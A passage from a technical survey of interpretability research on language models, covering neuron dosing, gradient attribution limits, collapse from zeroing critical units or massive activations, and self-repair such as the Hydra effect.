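Error correction of this kind should suppress a disturbance along one feature less than a disturbance spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by rotating the residual stream at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B by increasing angles and measuring how far the stream moved at the second-to-last layer. Their main candidates for feature directions were 33 average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each direction, and then for mixtures of two directions, they found the angle at which the plateau ended, meaning that the movement at the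 later layer passed a set threshold.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be a mixture's components along the two directions when the plateau breaks, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the amounts needed along each direction alone. The measurements fit the equation

$$\left(\frac{x_1}{r_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{x_2}{r_2}\right)^p = 1$$

$p$ is 2 if only the overall size of the disturbance matters, and infinite if each direction has its own independent threshold. The average $p$ was 2.42 for the matched-prompt directions, and 2.21 and 2.28 for two sets of directions found by automatic searches. Three kinds of control direction gave 2.03 to 2.05. The matched-prompt result also held in five other models.

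The effect is small. When $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equal, an even mixture has to be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as a push along one direction. At $p = 2.42$, the mixture has to be about 6% larger, compared with 41% if the thresholds were independent. Inaccurate estimates of the feature directions could explain part of this gap. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones.

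Even so, plateaus may be unrelated to superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that training may have made models robust around familiar activations, or that later layers may push any unfamiliar activation back towards familiar ones. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's original report argued that such results would follow from a model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions, with or without superposition. The value of $p$ is also not enough to identify features, since some directions with a high $p$ in a preliminary search did not otherwise behave like features.

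### One neuron at increasing doses

An ablation moves a component to one new value. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, instead gave single MLP neurons a range of doses. Each dose was a further multiple $t$ of the fixed vector $v$ that the neuron adds to the residual stream $r$. The important quantity is the size of the addition relative to the stream, $g = t\lVert v\rVert/\lVert r\rVert$. Because later layers rescale the stream before using it, Liu tracks only its direction. The vector $v$ is usually almost at right angles to $r$, so the cosine of the angle between the altered stream and $v$ is

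$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

The cosine is 0 when nothing is added and approaches 1 as the addition becomes much larger than everything else. Measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places.

One neuron in Qwen3-4B, at a suitable dose, switched the model's answers from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts, including "What is a computer?" The switch came at a cosine of about 0.3, when the addition was roughly a third as long as the stream. Above about 0.84, when the addition was one and a half times as long as the stream, the text broke down into repetition. Liu calls the lower limit the trigger and the upper one the collapse ceiling. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has similar limits, and between them the model answers "3+4=" with the product, 12, instead of the sum. Ten random neurons from each of the two layers, at comparable doses, never caused either switch.

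The trigger depends partly on how much text one reads. At a cosine of 0.28 the Qwen model switched to Chinese on the first token, but at 0.20 it took 96 tokens to switch. No dose of the arithmetic neuron gave a product within the first six tokens. The ceiling depends more on the model. Liu dosed 24 random neurons in each of eight models, and in seven of them the text collapsed when the addition averaged 1.4 to 1.8 times the length of the stream. In Gemma-3-4B it collapsed at an average of 0.31 times. Nearly all the length of Gemma's stream lies along one dimension, so an addition that is small by comparison can still overwhelm the other dimensions.

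On this account, a neuron can control a behaviour only if its trigger lies below its ceiling. Liu concedes that this is close to a definition, so the account must be tested by predicting the limits in advance. For eleven of fifteen held-out neurons, Liu correctly predicted whether there would be a usable range between its trigger and ceiling. Always predicting a range would have been right for ten. Liu did better at predicting the ceilings, with an average error of 0.14 in the cosine. All fifteen neurons affect whether a model refuses a request, so they do not test the account for language or arithmetic.

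Neurons with this much control may be uncommon. Liu tested 1,200 neurons to find one that turns prose into JSON, a structured data format, and 1,200 to find one that reverses the order of a sorted list, but found neither.

### What a gradient misses

Testing every neuron by changing its output by different amounts takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the effects from a gradient, which is the rate at which the margin responds to a very small change in a neuron's output. They multiply the gradient by the size of a larger change to estimate that change's effect. The estimate is accurate if the response is a straight line. If the response is flat around the neuron's current output, the estimate is close to zero, even when a larger change would have a large effect.

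Suppose a model has a margin of 2, dosing neuron A changes it to $2 - 4g^4/(g^4 + 0.3^4)$, and dosing neuron B changes it to $2 - 0.5g$.

| Dose $g$ | Margin with A | Margin with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 1.85 |
| 0.6 | −1.76 | 1.70 |

The gradient at zero dose is 0 for A and −0.5 for B, so ranking by gradient puts B first, although only A can flip the answer in this range. Actually applying a dose of 0.1 would not tell them apart either.

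Liu's neurons resemble A. By gradient, the language neuron ranked in the bottom few percent and the arithmetic neuron ranked last in a pool of 61. The second derivative, which measures how the slope changes, ranked the arithmetic neuron first in that pool. But it did not work as a general search method. Among 200 neurons in two Qwen models, those with the highest second derivatives had no real control over the arithmetic. Liu tested gradients only at the clean run, for the next token. Averaging the gradient over the whole range of doses might work better, since it would include the steep part of the curve.

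Ablation can also miss such a neuron. If the neuron normally adds little to the residual stream, removing it changes the stream's direction by far less than the trigger requires, so the output doesn't visibly change. Adding a large dose of the neuron's output can lead to the opposite error of giving it too much credit, because this shows that the neuron can switch the language, but not that the model uses it to choose a language in ordinary text.

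### A threshold or a steep slope?

Apart from rounding, none of these curves needs to contain a jump. The networks are built from continuous functions, so the change between doses would shrink towards zero with fine enough steps, even where the curve is steepest. Experiments can show whether the steepness arises inside the network or only when logits become probabilities and choices.

*Belief Dynamics* works through a case with no internal threshold. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes that a model represents concepts as directions and derives the effect of pushing an activation along one of them by an amount $m$. With two competing concepts, the log-odds of the favoured one rise in a straight line:

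$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + am$$

If $b = -6$ and $a = 20$, the probability is 2% at $m = 0.1$, 50% at 0.3 and 98% at 0.5. A researcher who recorded only which concept had the higher probability would report a trigger at 0.3. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reaches a similar result in a simplified model, where a push shifts the logits linearly, which reweights the token probabilities exponentially.

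As with accuracy curves, the margin helps to separate the two explanations. It should change linearly with the dose if there is no internal threshold, as it nearly does in some partial ablations, and stay flat before changing steeply if there is one. Janiak and colleagues' logit differences follow the second pattern, as does the first-token margin for Liu's language neuron. That margin crosses zero at a cosine of about 0.25, close to the observed trigger. The flat start cannot come from the geometry of the dose, because $g/\sqrt{1+g^2}$ rises fastest at zero. Such plots need to show single prompts, since an average over prompts that jump at different doses can look smooth.

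The arithmetic neuron gives a different result. Liu supplied the possible answers as fixed text and compared their log-probabilities. As the dose rose, the product's score relative to the sum's went from −3.5 to about −0.4 but never passed zero. When the model wrote its own answer, it switched to the product at a cosine of about 0.3. At least part of this trigger therefore seems to come from the model's own tokens feeding back into later steps. (The position of zero is uncertain, because products tend to be longer than sums and this lowers their score at every dose.)

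A more demanding test is whether the new state lasts after the dose stops, as it would if the dose had switched the network between two internal states. When Liu withdrew the dose partway through an answer, the arithmetic mostly went back to addition, but 83 to 100% of the Chinese answers stayed in Chinese. The Chinese text already written was enough to keep the model writing in Chinese. When Liu gave it a Chinese opening without any dose, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, but it never wrote in Chinese from its usual English opening.

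## Why can removing a handful of units wreck a whole model?

Removing three units, or even a single weight, can make a model collapse, which means it loses its general command of language and produces nonsense whatever the prompt. A single flipped answer is a narrower change, because the model can still get everything else right.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, 2025) searched for such units in 21 language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the input vectors of a 30-token Wikipedia passage 100 times and ranked every unit by the average change in its output. They then zeroed the units in that order, adding one at each step, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

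Wrecking a model took between 3 and 45 units, which the paper calls critical neurons. In Llama-3.3-70B, zeroing seven raised the perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 5.4 to 3.9 million, and the model answered "What is the capital of France?" with a row of backslashes. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing 45 raised it only from 7.4 to 101. Zeroing three units in Gemma-7B caused the largest rise, 20 orders of magnitude. The abstract seems to attribute that rise to a 72-billion-parameter model, but zeroing three units in that model raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,000.

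The search found the same units in a given model for almost any text longer than ten tokens. Zeroing the seven Llama units also wrecked two earlier 70B base models in the Llama 3 family, so the dependence probably dates from pretraining. Most of the critical units are in the MLP down-projections of the first and last layers. A down-projection is the matrix that turns neuron values into the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. A "critical neuron" there appears to be one coordinate of that vector, rather than a neuron in the sense used so far. Other parts are much less fragile. Zeroing the 1,000 top-ranked attention units in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity from 18 to 24.

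### Is the collapse a phase transition?

Perplexity typically stays almost flat as the first few units are removed, then jumps by orders of magnitude. Qin and colleagues call this a phase transition and attribute it to neurons that work as a group. But they always removed the units in order of rank, so a single unit late in the ranking would produce the same curve if removing it were enough to cause the jump.

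For two small Llama models they ruled this out by zeroing every combination of the four critical units. The results for Llama-3.2-1B are below, with the average loss per token (the natural logarithm of perplexity) added:

| Units zeroed | Perplexity | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 17.9 | 2.89 |
| most harmful one | 18.5 | 2.92 |
| most harmful two | 19.7 | 2.98 |
| most harmful three | 24.9 | 3.21 |
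| all four | 1,585,571 | 14.28 |

No three of the four units cause a collapse when removed, so the jump comes with the fourth removal, whatever the order. Llama-3.2-3B behaves the same way. The larger sets are harder to interpret because the search returns the shortest run of top-ranked units that does enough damage, and a smaller set that skips some of those units might also do enough. Many of the 45 units in Qwen2.5-32B could therefore play no part in the collapse.

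The loss column shows that perplexity exaggerates the damage, since removing all four units multiplies perplexity by 88,000 but the loss only by five. The jump is still real, because removing the last unit adds about 11 to the loss, while removing the other three together adds at most 0.33. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical unit zeroed, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three. Zeroing the second unit lowered the log-odds by 1.2, and zeroing the third lowered them by 12.

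Perplexity exaggerates the damage most when it is very high. A model that gave each of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. A higher value means that the model is giving high probability to wrong tokens, and perplexity can keep rising this way even when the model has little ability left to lose. Gemma's perplexity of $10^{21}$ therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it lost more ability than Llama did at $10^6$.

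The term "phase transition" describes the shape of the curve but doesn't explain it. In physics, a phase transition gets sharper as the system grows. The collapse shows no such trend across the Qwen2.5 models. It takes removing 3 units in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 45 in the 32-billion one and 3 in the 72-billion one.

### A few very large numbers

The best explanation starts with a few extremely large values in the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, a typical value has a magnitude of about 0.2, but Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found up to four with magnitudes from several hundred to about 2,600. These massive activations always occupy the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly after the second layer, hardly vary with the text, and fade in the last few layers.

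Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average values was also harmless, leaving perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy within 0.01 points of the original.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced these large activations back to individual weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. In an early MLP of Llama-7B, one neuron takes a large value, which a single down-projection weight amplifies and writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. The large activation persists because later layers only add to the stream. Zeroing this "super weight" shrank the activation by 75%, reduced average accuracy from 70% to 35%, and raised perplexity on web text from 7 to 764.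 Zeroing 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered average accuracy by less than one point.

The rest of the network depends on the large numbers partly through normalisation. Before each layer reads a token's vector, LLaMA2-7B divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, and a huge entry makes this divisor huge. At the first token, the two massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507. Suppose for simplicity that the other 4,094 entries all have a size of 0.2:

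| Massive activations left | Divisor | An entry of 0.2 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both | 46 | 0.004 |
| only the larger | 40 | 0.005 |
| only the smaller | 24 | 0.009 |
| neither | 0.2 | 1 |

Removing either one changes little because the other still dominates the divisor, but removing both makes every ordinary entry more than 200 times larger. If each unit can keep the divisor large by itself, a jump at the last unit, like the one in the small Llama models, could arise this way without any complex interaction between the units.

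*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that normalisation also turns these tokens into nearly identical vectors with only a few sizeable entries, whatever the original tokens were. Attention heads can therefore learn to recognise them, and in LLaMA2-7B most attention from the third layer on goes to the tokens with massive activations. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token has useful information for it. Sun and colleagues found that the sinks add almost the same vector at every position, so attending to them is harmless.

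Losing the sink spreads the damage to other tokens. Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 2 and each of 99 other tokens a score of −6. After softmax, the sink gets 97% of the attention and the other tokens share 3%. If the sink's score also falls to −6, the others share 99%. The head now adds about thirty times as much of their content to the stream, which changes the input to every later layer.

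### How far this explanation goes

An experiment by Qin and colleagues supports the role of size. When they multiplied the outputs of the seven critical units in Llama-3.3-70B by zero, perplexity rose from 5.5 to 3.9 million. Multiplying by −1, which reverses the sign but keeps the size, raised it only to 26. The divisor is calculated from squared values, so it stays the same when a value's sign is reversed.

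The same experiment shows that normalisation can't fully explain the collapse. A factor of 0.5 raised perplexity only to 6.1, but a factor of 0.3 raised it to 2,194, even though massive activations at 30% of their usual size would still dominate the divisor in the simplified calculation above. Llama-7B also collapsed with a quarter of its large number remaining. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight but restored the large number where it first appears, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must matter in other ways too.

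Qin and colleagues argue that their critical units are not just outliers in scale. The collapse was the same with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, which rules out rounding and overflow as causes but not a dependence on large values. The collapse also persisted when they removed normalisation from Llama-3.2-1B one layer at a time. This is weak evidence against the outlier explanation, because each test left normalisation in all the other layers.

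The damage also varies between models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that zeroing massive activations badly damaged LLaMA-2-7B, moderately damaged Falcon-7B and did no apparent harm to Falcon-2-11B. It found no clear way to predict which models would be damaged.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that zeroing the two largest down-projection weights had no measurable effect in five models, and concludes that the phenomenon is not universal. But this experiment chose weights by their size, whereas Yu and colleagues choose them by the spikes they produce. Qin and colleagues collapsed two of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, by removing 4 and 11 units, so these models are fragile too, though their largest weights are not the cause.

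### Super experts

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This design does not necessarily protect the model against the loss of any one part.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, in three consecutive early layers, build up the model's massive activations step by step. Removing all three eliminated the massive activations, raised perplexity from 8.7 to 60 and lowered the average score on nine tests from 70 to 55. Removing three random experts made no difference. Wesel (2025), in a company blog post titled *Language models are getting harder to kill*, reports that zeroing one weight in each of the same three experts made the model write nonsense, but that three other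 mixture-of-experts models stayed coherent after the same treatment.

Removing ten super experts from DeepSeek-R1's more than 15,000 experts lowered its average score on five demanding tests from 76 to 2, but raised its perplexity only from 3.3 to 5.2. Perplexity can therefore understate a collapse as well as exaggerate it, and a tenfold threshold like Qin and colleagues' would have missed this collapse.

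### Two vision-language models

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied two models that describe images, LLaVA-1.5-7b and InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b. They used images of ten kinds of object to rank the models' units, then set units to zero, starting with the highest-ranked. As they did so, they tracked perplexity and a CLIP score, which measures how well a text matches an image.

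Lu and colleagues describe two stages of damage as units are removed. Removing the first four units in one part of LLaVA's MLPs lowered the CLIP score for pictures of cars from 31 to 21, about the level of a random caption, while perplexity stayed stable. Removing the fifth made perplexity jump to thousands of times its original value, and the model produced only end-of-text tokens. InstructBLIP went through similar stages, but the second began only after 1,200 units had been removed.

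Perplexity understates the damage in the first stage, where the text already contained gibberish such as "archivi". The gap between the stages may partly be due to the different measures. Lu and colleagues describe perplexity as a test of whether the damaged model can still follow the original model's text, but they compute the CLIP score from text the damaged model writes by itself, where each wrong token becomes input for the next.

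Removing four units from the down-projection made LLaVA collapse for every kind of object, while InstructBLIP collapsed only after 1,000 to 14,400 were removed. LLaVA's result fits well with research on massive activations. Its language model is derived from LLaMA2-7B, where massive activations appear in two coordinates after the second layer and fade near the end. Two of the four units are in the second layer and two are in the second-to-last, so the first pair may create the massive activations and the second pair may remove them.

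InstructBLIP may be less robust than it appears from these numbers. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's units by the size of their activations, but ranked InstructBLIP's by that size multiplied by a gradient. A gradient can miss the units that matter most, as with Liu's neurons. InstructBLIP's language model also descends from Llama, which Yu and colleagues could wreck by zeroing a single weight. Ranking both models' units by the same method would show how much of the difference is real.

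By contrast, zeroing 17 to 30% of the units in LLaVA's vision encoder left the model able to write, but its text no longer matched the picture. The CLIP score fell below 22, while perplexity at most quadrupled.

### Removing whole layers

Removing a whole layer doesn't always do more damage than removing a few units. In 2016, Veit, Wilber and Belongie found that deleting almost any single block from a deep residual image classifier barely changed its error, and that the error rose gradually as they deleted more. In an older kind of network without a residual stream, however, deleting one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

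Language models also tolerate large cuts, though their test scores can drop suddenly. Gromov and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions until roughly half of their layers were removed, then fell to the level of guessing. After brief retraining, the loss on ordinary text rose smoothly over the same range, so at least part of the sudden drop seems to come from how the questions are scored.

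*Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) cut layers from language models and then trained the shortened models to turn texts into vectors for comparison. Performance fell only slightly when 30 to 50% of the model was removed, but it fell sharply once only about a billion parameters remained. This test is less severe than ablation because the shortened model can learn to work without the missing layers.

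Massive activations help explain why removing dozens of layers can do less damage than removing three units. Gromov and colleagues removed layers mainly from the deeper half of the model. This leaves the early layers that create the massive activations in place, so the remaining layers still receive roughly the kind of input they were trained on.

### A power supply is not a program

A computer can't play chess without its power supply, but the power supply doesn't choose the moves. It would be a similar mistake to credit any one game to the transistors whose removal stopped every video game in Jonas and Kording's experiment. A researcher who removes units from a language model and tests only one ability can easily mistake this kind of general support for a specific function, because that ability will disappear.

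Replacing an activation with its average tests whether the model relies on how that activation varies between prompts. The average is the same for every prompt, so it can't indicate whether the answer is "Paris" or "Rome". LLaMA2-7B worked just as well with its massive activations fixed this way, so the model needs them to be present but doesn't use them to carry information about the question. A name-mover head is different, since its output depends on which name it copies.

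A model can do without massive activations if it has another way to get the same effect. Sun and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with extra learned parameters that served the same function as attention sinks. It performed as well as the standard version and never developed massive activations.

Some abilities even survive the collapse. The handful of weights whose removal ruined OLMo-7B's perplexity were super weights, but zeroing them lowered the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, only from 73% to 61%. A multiple-choice test doesn't require the model to write anything. Much of what it needed to choose the right answer was evidently still there. (OLMo-1B, a smaller model, did fall to near guessing.)

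The same difference between choosing and writing an answer can make general damage look specific to one skill. Without its super experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than half of its score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, but only 4% of its score on ARC-Easy. Su and colleagues conclude that super experts matter particularly for mathematical reasoning, but GSM8K also requires a written solution, while ARC-Easy only requires choosing an answer. If damage gives each token a 1% chance of derailing the text, a 5-token answer survives 95% of the time and a 200-token solution only 13%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, also dropped from 72% to 5% on graduate-level science questions and from 63% to zero on programming. Showing that the loss is specific to maths would require comparing maths problems with other tasks that need equally long answers.

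## Why can removing an important component change so little?

Removing an important component sometimes does little harm because other components compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, and it requires no learning. Later layers compute their outputs from the residual stream, so an ablation that changes the stream also changes what those layers add to it, and some of these changes make the original answer more likely.

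Researchers first found self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. When Wang and colleagues removed its three name-mover heads, the margin hardly fell, because other heads copied "Mary" to the output instead. The team identified eight of these backup name-mover heads, in layers 9 to 11.

Later experiments also found little loss. Gong and colleagues measured a change of 0.28, about 11% of the original margin. *MURANO* (2026) reports that replacing the three heads' outputs with their averages even raised the margin slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Yet other tests in the same paper suggest that these heads are central. The heads put 81%, 74% and 46% of their attention on the indirect object. When the researchers replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a corrupted prompt, the margin fell most for these three.

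Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured how much more the backup heads matter once the name-movers are gone. On one sentence template, removing the name-movers lowered the margin by 0.46, removing the backup heads lowered it by 0.35, and removing both lowered it by 1.87. Removing the backup heads therefore lowers the margin by 1.41 when the name-movers are already gone, four times as much as when the name-movers are in place.

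To test whether the response of other heads protects the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers and held the heads their search had identified as backups at their clean outputs. The margin then fell sharply. But the word "backup" doesn't fit two of the original eight heads. They are in layer 9, alongside the earliest name-movers, so removing the name-movers doesn't change their output.

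### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a larger model and on a different task. They used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". For each prompt, they compared every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token with its total effect. They measured the total effect by resample ablation, replacing the layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts.

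For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. To find out why it was smaller, McGrath and colleagues remeasured the direct effect of every later layer in the ablated run. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

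Some of the compensation came from MLP layers near the end of the network, many of which push down the logit of the top token in the clean run. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer that had been promoting the token, these late MLPs pushed it down less. Changes in other attention layers mattered more when the ablated layer was early, but by layer 23 nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs. Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent repair on the IOI task is also opposition that was already present in the clean run.

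In the middle layers, the two sources together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that contributes 2.0 to the logit would appear to contribute only 0.6 when ablated. The compensation was most nearly proportional to the direct effect at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The pattern doesn't hold for the earliest layers, which have almost no direct effect but whose removal does a lot of damage.

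### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They used text from The Pile, a large general dataset, and ran most of the experiments on a million tokens. Their measure is

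$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect on that logit. If nothing else in the network changes, the two are equal and self-repair is zero.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Resample ablation replaces its output with one from unrelated text, which usually adds about zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the network has compensated for 60% of the head's lost contribution. If the logit rises by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6, which is more than the head originally contributed. If the logit falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda regard as breakage because the ablation has made later components work less well.

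A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers of every model they tested showed some repair, but it was usually incomplete. The amount varied so much between heads that no single figure, such as 70%, describes them all.

The variation between tokens was just as large. When the same head in Pythia-410M was removed, the rest of the network sometimes compensated for almost none of the lost contribution and sometimes for more than all of it. In the second case, the model predicted the next token better without the head. Another head had large direct effects, but their size did not clearly indicate how much the logit would change when the head was removed.

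Averaging can make such erratic behaviour look like reliable repair. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit on each of two tokens, and removing it lowers the logit by 0.5 on one token and raises it by 0.5 on the other. The average change is zero and the average repair is 100%, although neither logit returned to its original value.

These results only concern direct effects. A head that mainly supplies information to later heads could also have substitutes, but this measure would not detect them. Some of the repair also comes from the final rescaling of the stream rather than from other heads or neurons. Repair occurred even when heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B were removed, and because no attention or MLP layer follows those heads, only the rescaling can account for it.

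### Larger models may repair less

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. They gave each model IOI sentences and zeroed the heads that retrieve the correct name, starting with the largest contributors. The same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, so they compared the models at the point where the removed heads' direct contribution totalled 0.5 logits.

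In the smallest model, changes in the rest of the network added about 0.55 back to the margin, leaving it slightly higher than in the clean run. In the largest model, the margin fell by about 0.38, so the rest of the network offset less than a quarter of the loss.

The backup heads in the large models were still useful. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed a direct contribution of about 0.8 and held the heads that had compensated most at their clean outputs. Holding these heads fixed lowered the margin further in all six models. In the largest, the drop grew from 0.58 to 0.88.

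The trend also appeared when they compressed the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits instead of removing the heads. The margin fell by 55% of the lost contribution in the smallest model and by 91% in the largest, although the share did not rise steadily in between. A compression method that seems harmless on a small model could therefore do more damage to a large one. The evidence is limited to sentences built from templates, and the Pythia comparison included only one trained model of each size.

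### Copying without the main copying heads

Many models can continue a repeated passage, even one made of random tokens. Researchers attribute this to induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested how far six models depend on their best-known induction heads. (This is not the Wang of the IOI paper.)

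Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The first half is unpredictable, but a model that can copy should predict the second half well. Wang measured copying by how much lower the average loss was in the second half, and identified the five heads in each model that attended most strongly to the token to be copied. Wang also compared the weights of all the heads to see which could pass information to each other, and grouped them into communities accordingly. The table shows how much copying ability was lost when Wang mean-ablated the five heads, the community that contained most of them, or a random set of the same size from outside the community.

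| Model | Heads in community | Lost without five heads | Lost without community | Lost without random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

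A loss above 100% means the model predicted the second half worse than the first. GPT-2 medium is the clearest case. It kept 95% of its copying ability without its five strongest induction heads, but almost none without the 47-head community. The next smaller and next larger GPT-2 models differ greatly in how much they lose, so a researcher who studied only one model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

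Some other results are harder to interpret. In GPT-Neo, removing 32 random heads did about as much damage as removing the five induction heads, and Wang does not count this model as evidence. In GPT-2 large, the community contains a quarter of the model's heads, and removing it also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

These experiments show that the models have spare capacity for copying, but not necessarily that they repair themselves, because other heads may have been copying all along. Rushing and Nanda had the informal impression that induction heads do not benefit from self-repair. The two observations could both be right if many heads do the copying and none of them changes when a few are removed.

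The way Wang measured copying could also hide some of the damage. When a model gives the right token a probability close to 1, the margin can fall a lot before the score changes much.

Wang removed five heads from each GPT-2 model, which is 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% of those in GPT-2 large. The two larger models lost far less than the smallest one, but they also had a smaller share of their heads removed, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that larger models repair less. Gupta and colleagues matched the size of the lost contribution instead of the number of heads.

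### Why would training produce spare capacity?

A language model in normal use never has a head or layer missing, so, as McGrath and colleagues point out, the ability to withstand such a loss looks like a waste of parameters.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training method that sets random activations to zero at each step, which discourages the model from relying too much on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues tested this idea on a model trained without dropout and still found the Hydra effect, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. However, they did not compare versions of the same model trained with and without dropout, so dropout could still strengthen the effect in models trained with it, such as GPT-2.

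They suggest that training could have a similar effect even without dropout. If updates sometimes break a component by accident, a model that still works without that component will have an advantage. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. They also mention superposition as a possible cause, but they did not test either idea.

Models can learn to tolerate some kinds of damage without seeing them in training. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers in the test sequences. Their main model still predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of the input was corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it reached the same accuracy with 90% of the input corrupted.

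Garg and Beck treat recovery from a bad input as related to self-repair but distinct from it. Their sequences are also highly redundant, since a few intact numbers are often enough to work out the rule. The model could therefore tolerate errors without a special mechanism to correct them. In a separate test, they removed up to all eight heads from one layer at a time, and average accuracy on corrupted sequences stayed close to its original level.

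Rushing and Nanda favour an explanation they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a rough guess at the next token, and each layer tends to improve it. Several heads in different layers may be able to correct the same error in the guess, and the first one to do so leaves less for the others to correct. If that head is removed, the error is still there when a later head reads the stream, so the later head can correct it instead.

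Some of the evidence fits this account. In ordinary text, the backup name-movers sometimes copy names even when nothing is missing. They also start to copy names in the IOI task when given the stream that the name-movers normally receive. In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda found a head whose direct effect fell when they added its own output to its input, as if the output signalled that the task was done. But some circuits require several steps in a fixed order, which later layers can't easily repeat. Rushing and Nanda present the hypothesis as speculative.

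Self-repair might also be a side effect of something useful in normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), adjacent layers partly cancelled each other's additions to the residual stream in five of seven model families. A layer cancelled more when the layer before it had added more. If a layer were removed, the next layer would then cancel less, so the net loss would be smaller than the removed layer's contribution.

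Patrawala and colleagues found that this cancellation develops during training. In OLMo 7B, there was no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through training, but it had appeared by 21% and kept getting stronger. It was absent from two model families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, so it cannot explain the self-repair seen in GPT-2. The researchers suggest that dropout may have prevented the cancellation in both families, but they did not train models to test this.

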